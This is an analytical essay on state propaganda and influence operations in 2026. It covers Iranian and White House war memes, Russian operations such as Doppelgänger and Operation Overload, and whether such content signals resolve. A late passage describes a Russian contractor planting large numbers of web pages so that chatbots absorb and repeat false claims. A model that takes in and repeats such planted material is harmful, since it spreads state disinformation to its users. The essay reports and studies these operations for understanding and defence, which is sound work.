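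This is rare evidence of intent, and most of it counts against the signaling explanation, since a government can't show resolve with a post while hiding its part in it. Using RAND's name would also make little sense unless readers were meant to believe the claim. Some of the Bina material was written in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson, and it could have shown resolve if the Guards had openly issued it. But Anthropic lists impersonating a state spokesperson among the deceptions it uncovered, so this material may also have hidden its true source.

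The sample probably overstates how much Iranian propaganda is covert, because Anthropic looks for operations that try to deceive people or influence them covertly, usually while hiding their origin. A press officer who used Claude to draft an openly official threat might never appear in its investigations. The documents also provide no direct evidence about the burning carrier or the flag crowd, because Claude did not generate images.

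Documents written for a ministry also don't necessarily reveal what their writers privately expected to work. The users tied their campaigns to *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that makes propaganda a religious and strategic duty. An official can fulfil that duty, and justify a budget, by producing a lot of content that persuades nobody. An impressive manual might help with both even if its campaign never ran.

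The best evidence for signaling in these documents is a set of plans, with official ICCO branding, for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. A state funeral is held openly in the government's name. To hold a large one, the government has to bring people into the streets and keep order, and in wartime it may also have to gather its leaders within reach of enemy aircraft. A government unsure of its control would find this harder and more dangerous than a confident one would, so a well-attended funeral could be a costly signal in a way that a fake crowd cannot.

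Any government would plan a funeral for its leader, and Anthropic does not report what the planners wanted people to conclude from this one. Mourning, religious duty and a wish to rally supporters could all explain the plans. Claude could reduce the officials' paperwork, but they would still need real people to attend. Viewers abroad who remembered the fake crowds of January might not believe pictures of the funeral.

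## Official AI memes from Tehran and Washington

A faked picture of a burning carrier loses its value once people recognise it as fake, but during the same war both governments also published material that nobody would take for footage. An Iranian embassy posted the video of Jesus knocking Trump into a pit of fire, and the White House combined clips of cartoon bowling strikes with footage of real explosions in Iran. Such posts could show resolve without anyone believing them, as the signaling explanation requires. But viewers enjoyed many of these posts, unlike the slogans and poems in Huang's experiments, and that enjoyment alone could explain why a government would publish them.

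### Jokes from the embassies

Early in the war, Trump set a deadline of 8 p.m. for destroying Iranian civilisation. Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe replied on X that the time was inconvenient and asked for early afternoon or the middle of the night instead. Iran had also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, an oil route. When Trump demanded with expletives that Iran open it, the embassy in Zimbabwe answered "We've lost the keys", and the embassy in South Africa said to look under the flowerpot.

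Sikora and Bodnar call this style "shitposting", meaning low-effort, provocative posts meant to get a reaction. These replies were plain text, but the embassies used AI video for more elaborate jokes, such as Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of a 1980s pop song. A German content creator made that video, and it received 8.8 million views when the embassy in South Africa posted it. ASL19 found that embassies in different countries coordinated their posts and amplified one another, which suggests some central direction, though not that anyone in Tehran approved each joke.

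### What the 900 million views count

Sikora and Bodnar wrote their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. They compared about 150 X accounts of Iranian diplomats and officials in the 50 days before the war and the 50 days from 28 February. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | 50 days before the war | First 50 days of the war |
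|---|---|---|
| **Posts** | 10,500 | 40,000 |
| **Views** | 55 million | 896 million |
| **Likes** | 660,000 | 22 million |
| **Shares** | 4.3 million | 76 million |
| **Comments** | 191,000 | 870,000 |
| **Average views per post** | 5,200 | 22,400 |

The totals are views of everything these accounts posted, including the foreign minister's statements, so they don't measure how many views the AI memes received or how many people saw them. Part of the growth came from the accounts posting nearly four times as often, but the average post also got about four times as many views as before. Sikora and Bodnar judge that the war alone cannot explain the increase, but they don't compare Iran's accounts with those of other governments at war. The follower counts are better evidence that the jokes mattered. The embassy in Zimbabwe gained more than 71,000 followers in the week after its two replies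 to Trump.

Total shares outnumber likes by more than three to one, which is puzzling because the most-shared post had 46,000 shares and the most-liked had 216,000 likes. The share total may include shares of other people's posts that the embassies had reposted.

*How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) gives a second ISD figure, for two coordinated pro-Iranian networks on X that spread false and misleading claims as well as AI content. Their posts had over a billion views in the war's first month. Embassies amplified some of the networks' material, so adding the two ISD figures could count some views twice.

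### Explosive Media and its customer

The best-known Lego-style videos come from Explosive Media, a Tehran group that is not officially part of the state. In one, a plastic Trump sweats over an unanswered ceasefire request and holds a "VICTORY!" sign that turns out to read "I am a loser". Renée DiResta's *Time* essay describes others in which toy American soldiers walk into rivers of blood or go home in tiny coffins. Al Jazeera's *Vengeance For All* reports that the team has ten members, aged 19 to 25.

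Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026) estimates that at least 83 million users, and probably 200 million, saw one of the videos in March 2026. But it also describes the 83 million as "total views", which would mean fewer people. Only about 4 million of the views came through accounts located in Russia or Iran. State media helped spread the first video within hours of its release, but other people did most of the sharing after that.

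The Canadian analysts think the group is probably linked to Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. A man who appears in more than twenty of its Persian videos worked on social media for Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign, and Jalili's Telegram account later directed its subscribers to Explosive Media.

Mr Explosive, the group's spokesman, still presents it as independent, although he told the BBC that the government was a customer. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language report, says he told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in an interview posted on 30 November, that the government does not run the group. He listed music sales and licensing among its sources of income, and claimed that a member of the US armed forces donates part of his monthly pay, which would be good publicity for the group whether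 or not it is true.

A government can pay for some of a studio's videos without approving the rest, so being a customer makes it an author only in a weak sense. After heavy bombing of Lebanon, one video assured the Lebanese that the IRGC would not leave them behind, which is unusually close to a commitment. If an IRGC commander had made the promise under his own name, breaking it could have damaged Iran's standing with its allies. Because the video came from a studio that calls itself independent, Tehran can benefit from the promise and disown it later.

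The state did release some videos of this kind under its own name. According to NDTV's *Iran Mocks Trump, Netanyahu In Lego Video After Mojataba Khamenei's Appointment*, state media released a Lego-style animation of Mojtaba Khamenei's selection as Supreme Leader. State television also broadcast some of the viral videos. On 2 December 2026, the state broadcaster Press TV celebrated the studio's inclusion in a list of influential Muslims in *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026). Officials evidently regard the videos as a success worth being associated with.

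"Khamenei Is Back", an anime-style video of the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, directing missiles at Washington, looks much more like a threat. Oneindia's *Khamenei Is Back* describes missile launches, drone swarms and a sweating Trump, but it identifies the leader as Mojtaba's dead father, Ali Khamenei, so it may have the wrong name or describe a different video. As a signal of resolve, the video has the same weakness as the jokes, since a leader close to surrender could have circulated it as easily. It makes more sense as an attempt to rally supporters. In one scene Mojtaba recovers his father's ring, which presents him as the rightful heir, and this matters to Iranians deciding whether to follow him but hardly at all to the Pentagon.

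### The White House videos

In the opening days of the war, the White House posted roughly a dozen videos mixing military footage with films, games, cartoons and sport. The Irish Times' *Call of Duty and Top Gun memes* (2026), a Reuters report, describes one that begins with the shooting game *Call of Duty*. The game's kill scores appear after real explosions, while a narrator says "We're winning this fight". The video had over 58 million views. In another, the cartoon character SpongeBob keeps asking, between military explosions, whether viewers want to see him "do it again".

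It is unclear how much of this involved generative AI. DiResta counts the White House among the governments making AI content, and cites a video modelled on the Nintendo game *Wii Sports* as an example. Craig Silverman, who investigates digital deception, told Reuters that a social media manager could now produce something similar with AI tools in half an hour. But an editor can also put film clips next to strike footage without AI. The difference matters little for whether the videos signal resolve, since they were easy to make and not presented as real either way.

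Most of the strikes in the videos were real, so the videos contained evidence of capability, unlike the fabricated Iranian victories. Reuters found older stock footage of aircraft in one clip, but nobody seriously doubted that the United States could bomb Iran. The games and films added no further evidence of this capability.

Officials mostly described the audience as American. The White House told Landers (2026, *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war*) that the videos were a modern way to reach younger people and highlight military successes. The Independent's *Trump’s White House can’t manufacture support for Iran war* quotes a senior official who said that many young people somewhat supported the war and "our goal is to deliver content to them". In The Irish Times' *They’re toast and they know it* (2026), a defender of the administration's tone said the operation was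 demoralising the Iranian regime, but described this as the message for "the American people".

These statements fit an effort to rally supporters better than any other explanation. DiResta also concludes that the White House was performing dominance for people who already supported the war. James Glassman, who ran public diplomacy under President George W. Bush, complained that the government should instead be explaining to Iranians why it was bombing their country. Officials may have had aims they didn't mention, since someone trying to frighten Tehran would have little reason to tell a reporter.

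### Attention as the aim

DiResta's essay gives one explanation for both governments' memes. People on social media will share a post they don't agree with if it is compelling enough, and the posts that spread furthest put something familiar in a jarring setting, such as a children's toy in a war. A factual rebuttal looks humourless by comparison. She thinks persuasion is too narrow a measure of success, because viral posts also affect what people notice about a war and who seems ridiculous or triumphant.

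She gives an earlier example from April 2020, when China's Xinhua news agency released a Lego-style video in which a feverish Statue of Liberty argued with Chinese doctors about the coronavirus. A viewer might have forwarded it simply out of amazement that the Chinese government had made it. This suggests that a state might sign its memes to get them shared, rather than to prove resolve. "We've lost the keys" is funny and newsworthy because it came from an embassy, and would be a feeble joke from an anonymous account.

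The White House seemed to welcome attention from any source. Axios' *The gamification of war* (2026) reports that communications director Steven Cheung thanked CNN for running a segment on the "jarring" videos. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt claimed more than 2 billion impressions within days. According to NBC News Clone's *The White House compares deadly conflict to video games and movies* (2026), a rewritten version of an NBC report, she added that the point was to get people talking about the war's success. The most popular clips had around 60 million views each, so her figure probably includes reposts and brief appearances in people's feeds.

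Roger Stahl, who studies war and popular culture at the University of Georgia, suggested to Landers that the videos were also a distraction, because people arguing about SpongeBob weren't discussing fuel prices or dead soldiers.

Attention is rarely a government's final aim, though, and the wider effects DiResta describes overlap with persuasion. Someone who watches Lego videos for a week and ends up thinking that Iran is winning has changed their mind about the war, even if no single video argued for it. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* (2026) compares the videos with the leaflets and broadcasts that America's enemies aimed at its troops in earlier wars, which seldom reached people at home. Iran can now reach those people directly, and a video full of American coffins gives them a reason to want the war to end.

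### Whether mockery shows resolve

The White House videos were poor evidence of American resolve, because they showed only losses on the Iranian side. Stahl noted that they contained no human beings. People might enjoy watching air strikes and still refuse to lose thousands of soldiers, so an Iranian official would have learned more from American polls. In one poll cited by The Independent, nearly 60% of Trump's base opposed sending any ground troops.

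The Iranian memes dealt with America's resolve more than Iran's. The coffins and the sweating Trump imply that Washington will tire first. ASL19 found that the embassies also wrote about national endurance, which is a claim about Iran's own willingness to suffer. That claim can have an effect only if officials in Washington believe it, so it is cheap talk, like any other assurance of determination.

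The replies to Trump's threats are the best candidates for a real signal of resolve. A government that feared the 8 p.m. deadline would want to let Trump drop it quietly, and might have stayed silent. The embassy instead mocked the deadline in front of millions, which made it more embarrassing for Trump to do nothing and so perhaps made an attack more likely.

But the embassy may have thought that Trump was bluffing. In that case the joke reflected its diplomats' view of him rather than how much damage their government would accept. Trump did not destroy Iranian civilisation, but that is no evidence that the joke deterred him.

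A joke is also weaker evidence of resolve when a government expects it to go viral than when it expects it to fall flat, because even an irresolute government wants the attention. Suppose a reputation for defiance is worth 4 to Iran, and a joke carries a 10% risk of provoking an extra attack. A resolved government would lose 20 from the attack and an irresolute one 50, so their expected losses from joking are 2 and 5, and only the resolved government would joke. Suppose the joke also brings worldwide attention worth 4 to either government. If both joked, Washington would be only half convinced and the reputation would be worth 2, but the irresolute government would still gain 1 overall (2 + 4 − 5). Both would therefore joke, and Washington would learn nothing about Iran's resolve.

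Iran's conduct in the strait was much better evidence of its resolve than the memes were. Closing the strait exposed Iran to more American attacks, and in mid-June Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) still described an agreement to reopen it as unfinished. The joke about the keys turned out to be a fair description of Iranian policy, but an American official could have learned the same thing from tanker traffic.

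### What the governments staked by signing

Putting its embassies' names on the jokes did little to commit Iran to act, because the jokes contained few promises it could break. A meme showing Trump being slapped into a pit of fire, for example, made no promise that Iran could later be accused of breaking.

Posting memes under its own name exposed Iran to embarrassment. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that Iran's embassy in South Africa posted and then deleted an image of a rat in a Jewish skullcap riding a bald eagle. A government can lose sympathy over a post like that, but the damage is the same whether it keeps fighting or gives in. There is also no obvious reason why an irresolute government would mind the embarrassment more than a resolute one.

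The White House took larger political risks. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago called the treatment of war as a game "a profound moral failure". Good Morning America carried Senator Tammy Duckworth's response that six Americans were already dead when the White House boasted of a "flawless victory". The actor Ben Stiller asked the White House to remove a clip from his film *Tropic Thunder*. Landers reported that the *Call of Duty* video eventually came down. Matthew Baum, who studies political communication at Harvard, saw a risk among Trump's supporters, because he had campaigned on staying out of foreign conflicts and some of them opposed the war.

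Trump would have suffered most of this harm, too, however the war ended. His boasts of victory might have made concessions slightly harder, since opponents could replay the boasts if he made any. But a president who has already announced that he is winning can stop whenever he likes and say the job is done. Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026) reports that in July Trump posted videos of explosions during new strikes while also promoting the end of the war. If he publishes such footage both when he is escalating and when he wants to finish, Tehran can't use it to tell which he intends.

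### What viewers thought

No poll or experiment seems to have measured whether either side's memes changed anyone's estimate of its resolve. Axios asserted that the White House videos had worked exactly as intended, partly by projecting strength, but cited no evidence from viewers. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said it was unclear how influential the Iranian memes had been. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that questions remain about whether AI influence campaigns affect public opinion at all.

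In March, 56% of Americans in a PBS News/NPR/Marist poll opposed military action in Iran. Young people were the audience the White House most wanted to reach, but in an NBC poll, two-thirds of voters under 35 thought the United States should not have struck, the highest share of any age group. That poll did not compare people who had seen the videos with people who hadn't, so it doesn't prove that the videos failed.

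Mediaite's *Trump White House Thanks MS NOW for Amplifying Its Iran War Videos* reports that Cheung credited the videos with a "positive effect on polling" after a television host mentioned a *Washington Post* poll in which opposition to the strikes had softened. The White House had little basis for claiming success, because events in the war could have produced the same change.

Researchers could separate these effects by showing some people an embassy's meme, others a plain official refusal and others nothing, then asking all of them how long they think Iran would keep the strait closed under attack. Comparing the meme with the plain refusal would isolate the effect of the humour. But the participants would probably be ordinary citizens, not the officials who decide whether to attack.

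### Memes from a democracy

The theory of propaganda as a show of strength originally described governments that could force people to take part. The White House could not force anyone to watch its SpongeBob video or stop Stiller from complaining, so its videos could not demonstrate that kind of control.

The videos might have demonstrated Trump's control over his party. Republicans who spoke to NBC mostly praised them, and outsiders could conclude that Trump can break the conventions of wartime communication without losing his party's support. But the Senate aide who called the posts "badass" spoke anonymously, had no need to flatter anyone, and probably just liked them.

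The White House also published such material outside the war. In January 2026, a month before the bombing began, it responded to criticism of an altered image it had posted by saying that the memes would continue (Fortune, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, 2026). In September, PBS News' *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (2026) contrasted the fantasy in his posts with his difficulties over inflation, manufacturing and Iran. But *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai, 2026) argues that Trump's base now takes his memes literally as well as seriously, which would make them persuasion after all.

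This White House posts memes about almost everything, so an Iranian official who knew that would have little reason to read much into one about bombing, whatever supporters believe.

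## Russian operations that gain from being noticed

Iran's embassies and the White House posted memes under their own names, but most Russian influence operations hide who runs them. Some people behind these operations have still announced themselves, and others have told Moscow that their exposure was a success, even though exposure ought to ruin such an operation by giving readers good reason to distrust its stories.

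### Two boasts about American elections

On the Friday before the US midterm elections of November 2018, somebody registered a website in the name of the "American Department" of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the company that had run fake American personas in 2016. Its message to Americans was "Your intelligence agencies are powerless" (Washington Times, 2018). Its creators claimed to have thousands of social media accounts working around the clock for politicians useful to Russia. The site also had an election countdown timer, according to a Facebook report quoted by the University of Southern California's election security project (USC, 2021). A Twitter account using the IRA's initials privately sent the link to the news outlet Think Progress.

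The day before the vote, Facebook blocked more than 100 accounts after a tip from American law enforcement. On election night the website listed over 90 Instagram accounts as its own, several of them already blocked, and said that Facebook and the intelligence agencies had found only one twenty-fifth of its network, which would imply roughly 2,500 accounts. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* gives Facebook's final count as 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six pages.

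About 1.25 million users followed at least one of the network's accounts, and one of them, a fan account for the comedian John Oliver, had over 95,000 followers. But reaching that many people is far from deciding an election. It is also uncertain who made the boast. The site's registration listed a Russian company that the FBI had accused of passing money to the IRA, but Facebook said only that the accounts "may have been connected" to the IRA. The Kremlin denied that Russia had ever interfered in any country's elections.

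By publishing the list, the site's owners gave up any accounts on it that still worked. They lost little, because Facebook was already removing the accounts and most people had finished voting. A network with nothing in reserve could have done the same, so publishing the list did not show that the network was large. The boast was a bluff about capability, and it could impress only people who believed that thousands of accounts remained undetected.

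Four years later, Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with ties to President Vladimir Putin, made a similar claim. American prosecutors had charged him with masterminding the IRA's interference, and according to WHYY's *Putin-linked businessman admits to US election meddling*, he had rejected the accusations for years. On 7 November 2022, the day before the next midterms, he was asked about a Bloomberg report of new Russian meddling. He replied, "Gentlemen, we interfered, we are interfering and we will interfere," in a translation published by The Moscow Times (2022). His catering firm's press service posted the statement on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Reuters' *Russia's Prigozhin admits interfering in US elections* (2022) called it the first such admission from anyone Washington had formally implicated.

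Prigozhin had little left to lose by confessing, because the United States had already charged and sanctioned him. This weakens the usual reason to believe a confession over an anonymous website, which is that the speaker risks punishment. He also gave no details that anyone could check. He may have been thinking mainly of Russian readers, with whom a reputation for outwitting Washington could help him. And since he held no government post, the Kremlin could benefit from the boast without making it. Prigozhin is now dead and the IRA defunct, but other Russian contractors have continued the interference he promised.

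### Perception hacking

Facebook calls this tactic perception hacking. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020), the company's head of security policy described operators who exploit the public's expectation of widespread interference to seem more powerful than they are. Besides the 2018 website, he gave an Iranian example from October 2020, in which operators claimed in emails that they had hacked into American voting systems. Facebook investigated and found a small, mostly dormant network of related accounts. Its pages had about 120 followers and its Instagram accounts had about 700.

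The tactic works because many people already assume that foreign interference is everywhere, so they don't demand much proof from someone who admits to it. The operators can make voters doubt a result without changing any votes. If a platform or government then announces that it has caught them, this can make their boast more believable, since neither wants to make Russian trolls look effective.

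Perception hacking resembles signaling because it is meant to change what people think of the sender. But it only works on people who believe the sender's claim, so it is a form of persuasion, like the faked pictures of the burning carrier. Weak operators can use it, unlike the costly propaganda in Huang's model, and they need it more than strong ones do. Someone who sees through it might reasonably conclude that the operator has little real influence.

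Gleicher advised people to see these campaigns as "small and ineffective". Facebook had an interest in saying so, because the campaigns were on its platform, but the follower counts for the Iranian network support his assessment.

### The Social Design Agency and its client

Doppelgänger, which began in the summer of 2022, copied the websites of real news outlets and planted one false story on each copy, where all the other links led to the genuine site. Its operators then posted comments on social media to draw readers to the story. Researchers identified it as Russian almost immediately and exposed it repeatedly, but it continued.

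In 2024 an anonymous source gave German and Estonian journalists about 3,000 files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow contractor behind the Doppelgänger operation. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discusses them in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). In some of its reports, the agency boasted about Western coverage of its work before giving any figures for the work itself. Staff translated press clippings, and sometimes the newspapers' logos, into Russian, and one spreadsheet listed 163 press reports. The first sentence of a promotional video for Putin's administration included the name Doppelgänger, which Western researchers had invented. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a leaked video, probably the same one, in which the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze,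 wears a camouflage hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops".

Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was the Kremlin, because the Kremlin was paying. The agency could prove that German newspapers had written about a fake article, which was easier than proving that the article had changed a German voter's mind. Rid sees a precedent in the inflated claims of Cold War operators.

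This is signaling in the economist's sense, but the sender is a company trying to convince a customer that it is good at its job. Press coverage is better evidence of that than the company's own figures, because the company did not write it. It is still poor evidence, because careless operators get caught more often than careful ones, so a client who rewards exposure will sometimes reward carelessness.

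The agency's own figures are even less trustworthy. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the SDA produced 33.9 million social media comments in the first third of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Rid put the SDA's staff at a little over 100, and the logs he examined looked like the work of people, with mistakes and irregular gaps between posting a comment and taking a screenshot. If the staff had written all the comments, each person would have had to post one every ten seconds throughout an eight-hour day. Either software produced most of the comments, or somebody inflated the number.

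Rid's argument is convincing about the agency but less conclusive about the Kremlin. Reports written to win funding emphasize what the writers think the funder likes, so they don't show what the funder privately wanted. If Kremlin officials wanted Western publics to fear Russian interference, the agency delivered what they were paying for when it prompted alarmed headlines. Rid himself thinks much of the agency's effect came from Western fear. Budget records might help clarify what the Kremlin wanted by showing whether money followed press coverage or evidence of changed opinions.

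Another leak, covering May 2023 to April 2026, suggests that the agency kept its habits after the first. Bloomberg reviewed 73 of the leaked files for *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). The agency claimed 86 million views for a false story that the Ukrainian president had bought apartments in Dubai, including 10 million from 19 "project contractors" who had shared it. It counted 10.6 million views for a story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a French villa, and someone noted in a chat message that the story's success had forced him to deny it. He still won a decisive election victory. The team behind Doppelgänger seems to have claimed that it persuaded people too. *Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) quotes the line "Our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens".

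The agency did not welcome all exposure. In September 2024 the US Justice Department published material that referred to minutes Gambashidze had taken. That December, someone in the agency's chats asked why "Ilya" had kept records of closed meetings. The agency also planned a reference site aimed at Armenians and intended to host it in Turkey to conceal that Russians ran it. According to *Projects 2026*, a translation of one of the leaked plans on Khodorkovsky's blog, the agency called its operations "cognitive strikes" and meant them to hide Russia's involvement. The agency liked headlines about its reach, but it did not want to identify itself as the source of its work. That is hard to reconcile with an attempt to show Russia's resolve.

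### Operation Overload writes to the fact-checkers

The people behind Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also called Matryoshka, post fakes online and then email newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking them to investigate. *Operation Overload*, a June 2024 report by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, found that the campaign had targeted more than 800 organisations. Most of the fakes, which included videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti, attacked Ukraine, France or Germany.

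CheckFirst suggested that the operators wanted to waste journalists' time, or to get debunks published. A debunk can carry a false story to people who would never have seen the original, but those people also learn that the story is false. The operators must therefore be hoping that some readers remember the story better than the correction, or they may just want people to talk about it.

AI tools later helped the campaign grow. CheckFirst's third report on it counted more than 700 emails from September 2024 onwards. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports 587 separate fakes in eight months. The operators made most of them with AI, largely free consumer tools, which let them turn one false story into several pieces of content. That is only two or three a day, which a small team could manage. Much of the burden on fact-checkers came from the emails and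 from accounts reposting the same material.

By the time WIRED reported on the campaign, Bluesky had suspended 65% of the accounts researchers had identified on its platform, while X had done very little. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the campaign's effect on fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe fell sharply once they knew what to look for and had improved their digital security. The operators continued anyway, and HSToday's *Report Highlights AI-Driven Russian Bot Network Using Scandals for Influence Operations* describes the same network in February 2026 using AI content to link Western politicians to Jeffrey Epstein's crimes.

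Overload is one of the clearest examples of an operation designed to attract attention, but it is a poor candidate for a signal of resolve. The emails don't come from the Russian government and don't threaten anybody. A fact-checker who traces them learns that somebody is willing to spend a lot of time bothering fact-checkers on Russia's behalf, which doesn't show what Russia would do in a war.

### What Graphika found

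Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined nine documented operations in *Cheap Tricks*, a paper for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. They checked whether generative AI had made propaganda more convincing, as many researchers expected when the tools became widely available.

| Operation | Side it favoured | What its operators used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| **Doppelgänger** | Russia | False stories on copies of real news sites |
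| **CopyCop** | Russia | Rewriting and translating real news for invented local outlets |
| **Spamouflage** | China | Fake Americans and video presenters |
| **Falsos Amigos** | China | Summaries and translations of Chinese state media articles |
| **Shadow Play** | China | Voiceovers and preview images for YouTube videos |
| **Sneer Review** | China | Short posts and comments |
| **Operation Overload** | Russia | Voiceovers and altered videos of European officials |
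| **Operation Undercut** | Russia | Political cartoons and altered videos |
| **Celebrity impersonations** | India | Imitations of voices such as Oprah Winfrey's |

AI helped the operators produce more content faster. CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and Shadow Play had made over 4,500 videos by 2023. But the quality stayed low. CopyCop's operators left instructions to the AI model in published articles, and the lips of Spamouflage's presenters didn't match their words. The Falsos Amigos network existed to disguise where its articles came from, yet some of its images carried the logo of the Chinese broadcaster CGTN.

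Judging by likes, comments and shares, hardly any of this reached people outside the operations' own accounts and existing sympathisers. However, Shadow Play's channels gathered 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of their videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. The celebrity videos also gained views but not likes. France's agency for countering foreign digital interference judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, despite minimal engagement with its posts.

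Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that AI would increase both the scale and the persuasiveness of influence operations. Graphika's cases support the prediction about scale but not the one about persuasiveness. However, the cases include only operations that researchers caught, and clumsy operations are easier to catch. The findings are also a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

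CopyCop's low engagement may also understate its audience. CopyCop appears to be at least part of the Storm-1516 network, since both have links to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank with ties to the Russian government. Storm-1516 published 34 false claims about France and Germany from January 2025. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites NewsGuard figures showing that these claims drew 274 million views by early 2026, or about 8 million each. Fake accounts may have supplied some of those views, but Storm-1516 shows that Russian propagandists still seek large audiences and sometimes appear to reach them.

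### Why so much of it stays bad

When a government keeps paying for propaganda that nobody reads, the low engagement is very weak evidence that the propaganda has some other purpose, such as showing resolve. Most deceptive networks fail to find an audience whatever they are for. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026) examined 49 networks on Facebook and Instagram. Three of them accounted for over 70% of the users reached, and two of those three seem to have used politics to make money. Many of the other 46 presumably wanted readers too.

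Some of the crudeness is incompetence. Nobody gains from leaving an AI prompt in a headline, and Rid found the SDA unprofessional in its security, record-keeping and much else. But if incompetence were the main cause, quality should rise as the tools improve, and operators should correct mistakes after researchers publish them. Operators who repeat the same mistakes for years probably have no reason to care about them.

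Contractors paid for volume, views or press mentions may well have no reason to care whether an operation signals resolve. Shekhovtsov (2025), in *The Kremlin’s New Contractors*, describes a Russian market for political warfare in which the SDA is only one supplier. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that hacked files confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia considered the architect of Storm-1516. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that some accounts using Sneer Review's methods supported China and others attacked it, a mix that a government signaling its resolve would be unlikely to pay for. They suspect a commercial operator with several clients.

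This explanation is the best documented, though the documents come mainly from one agency. Researchers could test it further with contracts, which would show what triggers payment and whether output rises just before reports are due. But it mostly explains the suppliers' behavior. The Kremlin might keep buying because it believes misleading figures, because the officials in charge want to impress their own superiors, or because it values the alarm that exposure causes.

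An attempt to flood the information space would explain both the quantity and the poor quality of the material. If that were the aim, output should jump when news breaks that Moscow wants to bury. Researchers would have to judge success by whether people who saw the material became less willing to follow the subject or trust anything they read about it, rather than by likes and shares. For Overload, they could also measure how many hours fact-checkers lost. The campaign continued after its effect on some fact-checkers had faded, which suggests that its operators either didn't notice or were being paid to continue.

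Human readers matter least when the text is meant for machines. According to an SDA planning document dated January 2026, a project aimed at Germany had created 200,000 web pages. Staff were to edit 100 articles a month for search engines and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. The SDA hopes chatbots will find the false pages and repeat them. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that the agency was flooding the internet with material that cross-references its own stories. She worries most about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to keep manipulated sources out of training data.

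A page planted for chatbots could succeed even if it had no human visitors and was badly written. Researchers can test this idea by asking chatbots, in German or Armenian, about claims that appear only on the planted pages. The SDA's figures are self-reported. An internet provider suspended three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia within about five months of their creation. Planting text for chatbots also can't explain why anyone would email fakes to fact-checkers.

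The signaling explanation would need evidence that Moscow wants Western governments to know it is behind these operations, and that knowing this makes them think Russia is more willing to accept losses. The most promising evidence is that the operations have continued despite punishment. The United States sanctioned Gambashidze in 2024 and the Justice Department moved against Doppelgänger's websites, yet the agency was still drawing up plans in April 2026. Western officials could fairly conclude that the Kremlin considers this work worth the penalties. But the penalties fell largely on contractors and were minor compared with the losses of a war, so this is evidence that Russia is determined to keep meddling, but hardly any evidence that it is willing to fight.

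An internal order to leave traces of Russian involvement would be much stronger evidence that Russia meant to signal resolve, especially if operators hid less when Moscow was making military threats. Published accounts of the leaked files describe plans to conceal Russia's role, and none mentions an order to reveal it.

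## Comparing the cases: detection and deterrence

The main cases appear below, alongside the crude Chinese state messaging that Huang studied, which involved no AI.

| Case | Who signed it | Must viewers believe it? | Likely audience | Cost behind it | Rival aim that also fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crude Chinese messaging (no AI)** | Chinese state media | No | Chinese citizens | Control of the media | Ordinary intimidation |
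| **Kharg video** | Trump | No | Tehran or Trump's supporters | Almost none | Rallying supporters |
| **Taiwan drill posters and animations** | Eastern Theater Command | No | Taiwanese and Chinese public | Ships, aircraft and rockets | Demoralising Taiwan, pleasing nationalists |
| **Taipei drone footage** | Eastern Theater Command | Yes | Taiwanese public | The same drill | Persuasion |
| **Burning carrier** | State media made the claim; the makers of the clips are unknown | Yes | Iranians and foreigners | Almost none | Persuasion, income from X |
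| **Flag crowd** | Iranian state media | Yes, or think that others do | Iranians | Almost none | Persuasion |
| **Embassy jokes and memes** | Iranian embassies | No | Foreign public | A small risk of provoking an attack | Attention, persuasion |
| **Lego-style videos** | Explosive Media, which calls itself independent | No | Americans | A studio's fees | Persuasion, income |
| **White House war videos** | The White House | No | Young Americans | Criticism at home | Rallying supporters |
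| **Boasts about American elections** | The IRA's name in 2018, Prigozhin in 2022 | Yes | American voters, Russian readers | Almost none | Persuasion |
| **Doppelgänger** | Nobody | Yes | European readers, the Kremlin | Staff, sanctions | Pleasing the funder |
| **Operation Overload** | Nobody | Not necessarily | Newsrooms and fact-checkers | Staff time | Flooding |

Content that worked only if viewers believed it mostly made claims about capability, such as a hit on a carrier or a huge network of hidden accounts, while content that worked even if they didn't believe it mostly expressed an attitude. This makes sense because a faked missile strike is no evidence that the missile works, but an embassy that posts an AI-generated video mocking Trump has still mocked him.

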